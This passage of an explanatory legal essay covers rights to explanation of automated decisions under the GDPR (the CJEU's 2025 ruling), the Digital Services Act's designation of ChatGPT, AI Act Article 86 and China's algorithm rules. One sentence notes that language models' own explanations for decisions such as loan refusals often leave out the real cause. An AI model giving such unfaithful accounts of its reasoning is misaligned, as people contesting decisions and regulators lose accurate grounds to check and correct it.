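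On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU answered the Vienna court's question about what the GDPR required. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The Court reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. The explanation must therefore be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the company used.

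Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. Sending CK the formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough. But the Court also held that a company must explain its process even when it is complicated. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different, which a counterfactual test measures.

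The words "actually applied" come close to requiring a faithful explanation. The Court held that if the agency's real assessment differed from the result it had reported to CK, the agency had to explain how it reached the real assessment. A company therefore can't satisfy the law by describing a method it didn't use. By the same reasoning, a bank couldn't safely rely on a language model's own explanation for refusing a loan, because such explanations often leave out the real cause.

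The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise the secrets of the company or a third party, and the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this.

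Designers who pay to use another company's model can't refuse an explanation simply because the supplier treats the model's workings as secret. They can still run counterfactual tests on the person's data and report the results.

These rules may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa (2026), a critic of the plan, wrote that it would replace the general ban on solely automated decisions with looser rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Parliament should settle its position in February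 2027. The Council and Parliament must then negotiate. For now, the existing Article 22 and the Court's reading of Article 15 apply.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act has rules for recommender systems that apply regardless of how serious a decision is. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, along with any options users have to change those parameters. Platforms must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

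Instagram and TikTok clearly have to follow both articles. But Article 27 requires a general description, which can be the same for every user. It doesn't require Instagram to tell someone why painting videos replaced cookery videos in their feed last week.

Chatbots fit these rules less well. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at a user's request, whereas a chatbot mostly answers one person in private. On 31 August 2026 the Commission instead designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It was the first AI chatbot to receive a designation, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring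 159.1 million users* (2026).

Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes answers, instead of returning a list of links, counts as a search engine. Before the Commission designated ChatGPT as one, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that such a service should count, because classification should depend on what a service does. The Commission's reasoning was similar. According to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*, the Commission's reason was that ChatGPT responds to users' questions, including by searching the web.

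OpenAI still has a few weeks to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts it in January 2027. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

It's unclear how the designation affects memory. Article 27 names only online platforms, so it doesn't obviously apply to a search engine. Article 38 does name search engines, but the act defines a recommender system as one that an online platform uses. A narrow reading of that definition would leave Article 38 with no effect on search engines, so the Commission will probably read it more broadly. Even then, OpenAI could argue that a reply written from memory without a web search isn't a search result. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to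 remain open until the Commission begins supervising the service.

If Article 38 does cover ChatGPT's restaurant suggestions, switching off memory may not be enough to comply. The act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's preferences or interests. A model that infers a user's diet from the current conversation and leaves out steakhouses is arguably profiling the user even with memory off. But an assistant that ignored the current conversation would be useless, so regulators will need to decide which uses of the conversation count as profiling.

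### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and public benefits, but not restaurant suggestions.

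The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, not directly on the designers who built it. The right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect, because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it may be mainly useful when a person relied on an AI system's output to make the decision.

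On paper, this right already applies, though its start date is less clear than it looks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), the AI part of the omnibus package, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but didn't amend Article 86 or the act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that duties the regulation doesn't specifically address keep their original dates.

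But the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is among the postponed provisions. An employer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, while a rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to a list that already exists. The act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A lender that keeps using an old system unchanged might therefore avoid Article 86 well after 2027.

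The same regulation gives regulators stronger powers than users have. The Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems that qualify as very large search engines, including ChatGPT. The Office can order a company to provide access to its system, explain it, and keep the data and documents needed for an investigation. It can also fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company could therefore be fined for a plausible explanation that turned out to be unfaithful, even if the company had believed it.

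### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

China regulates ordinary personalisation more directly. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover algorithms that generate content as well as those that rank or filter it, so they can apply to chatbots. Providers must tell users clearly that they use such algorithms and publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main workings. They must also offer either an option that isn't based on the user's personal characteristics or an easy way to switch the recommendations off. In the EU, only services with at least 45 million monthly users must offer an option without profiling.

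Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags about their personal characteristics that the system uses for recommendations. The note "user is strictly vegetarian" looks very much like such a tag. If so, a user could delete it without having to show that it caused harm. But the rule was written for tags, and it is less clear how it applies to a trait that a model infers afresh in each conversation.

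China also sets a threshold for individual explanations. If an algorithm has a major effect on users' rights and interests, the provider must explain it. The Personal Information Protection Law also lets people demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them. A missing steakhouse would probably fall below this threshold, as it does in the EU.

### Which duties call for evidence of influence?

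| Duty | Does it cover the restaurant suggestion? | What the company has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: copy of personal data | Yes | All the stored data, with any known sources |
| GDPR: explanation of an automated decision | No | The method actually applied to the person's data |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Probably not for ChatGPT | The main criteria and why some matter more |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Possibly for ChatGPT, from about January 2027 | An option without profiling |
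| AI Act, Article 86 | No | The system's role and the decision's main elements |
| China: user tags | Probably | The tags, with a way to delete them |

A complete list of stored notes would mostly meet the first and last duties. The source displays under individual replies would not, because each covers only one reply and leaves items out.

Article 38 requires a working option, not an explanation. A company still needs evidence that the option works, which it could get by comparing accounts with different histories. For Article 27, a company needs evidence of how much each criterion affects the results across many users, because it can't honestly rank its criteria without it.

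The explanations required by the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act call for evidence about a single person's case. Suppose a bank's assistant refuses a loan after reading an application that mentions a missed payment and a low income. A list of sources would show both facts but not whether either affected the decision. The bank could rerun the application 100 times with a higher income and report, for example, that the assistant approved it in 95 of those runs.

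The bank would also have to change the two facts together, in case either alone is enough for a refusal. Otherwise it might tell the applicant that neither fact made a difference, and the applicant would not know what to contest.
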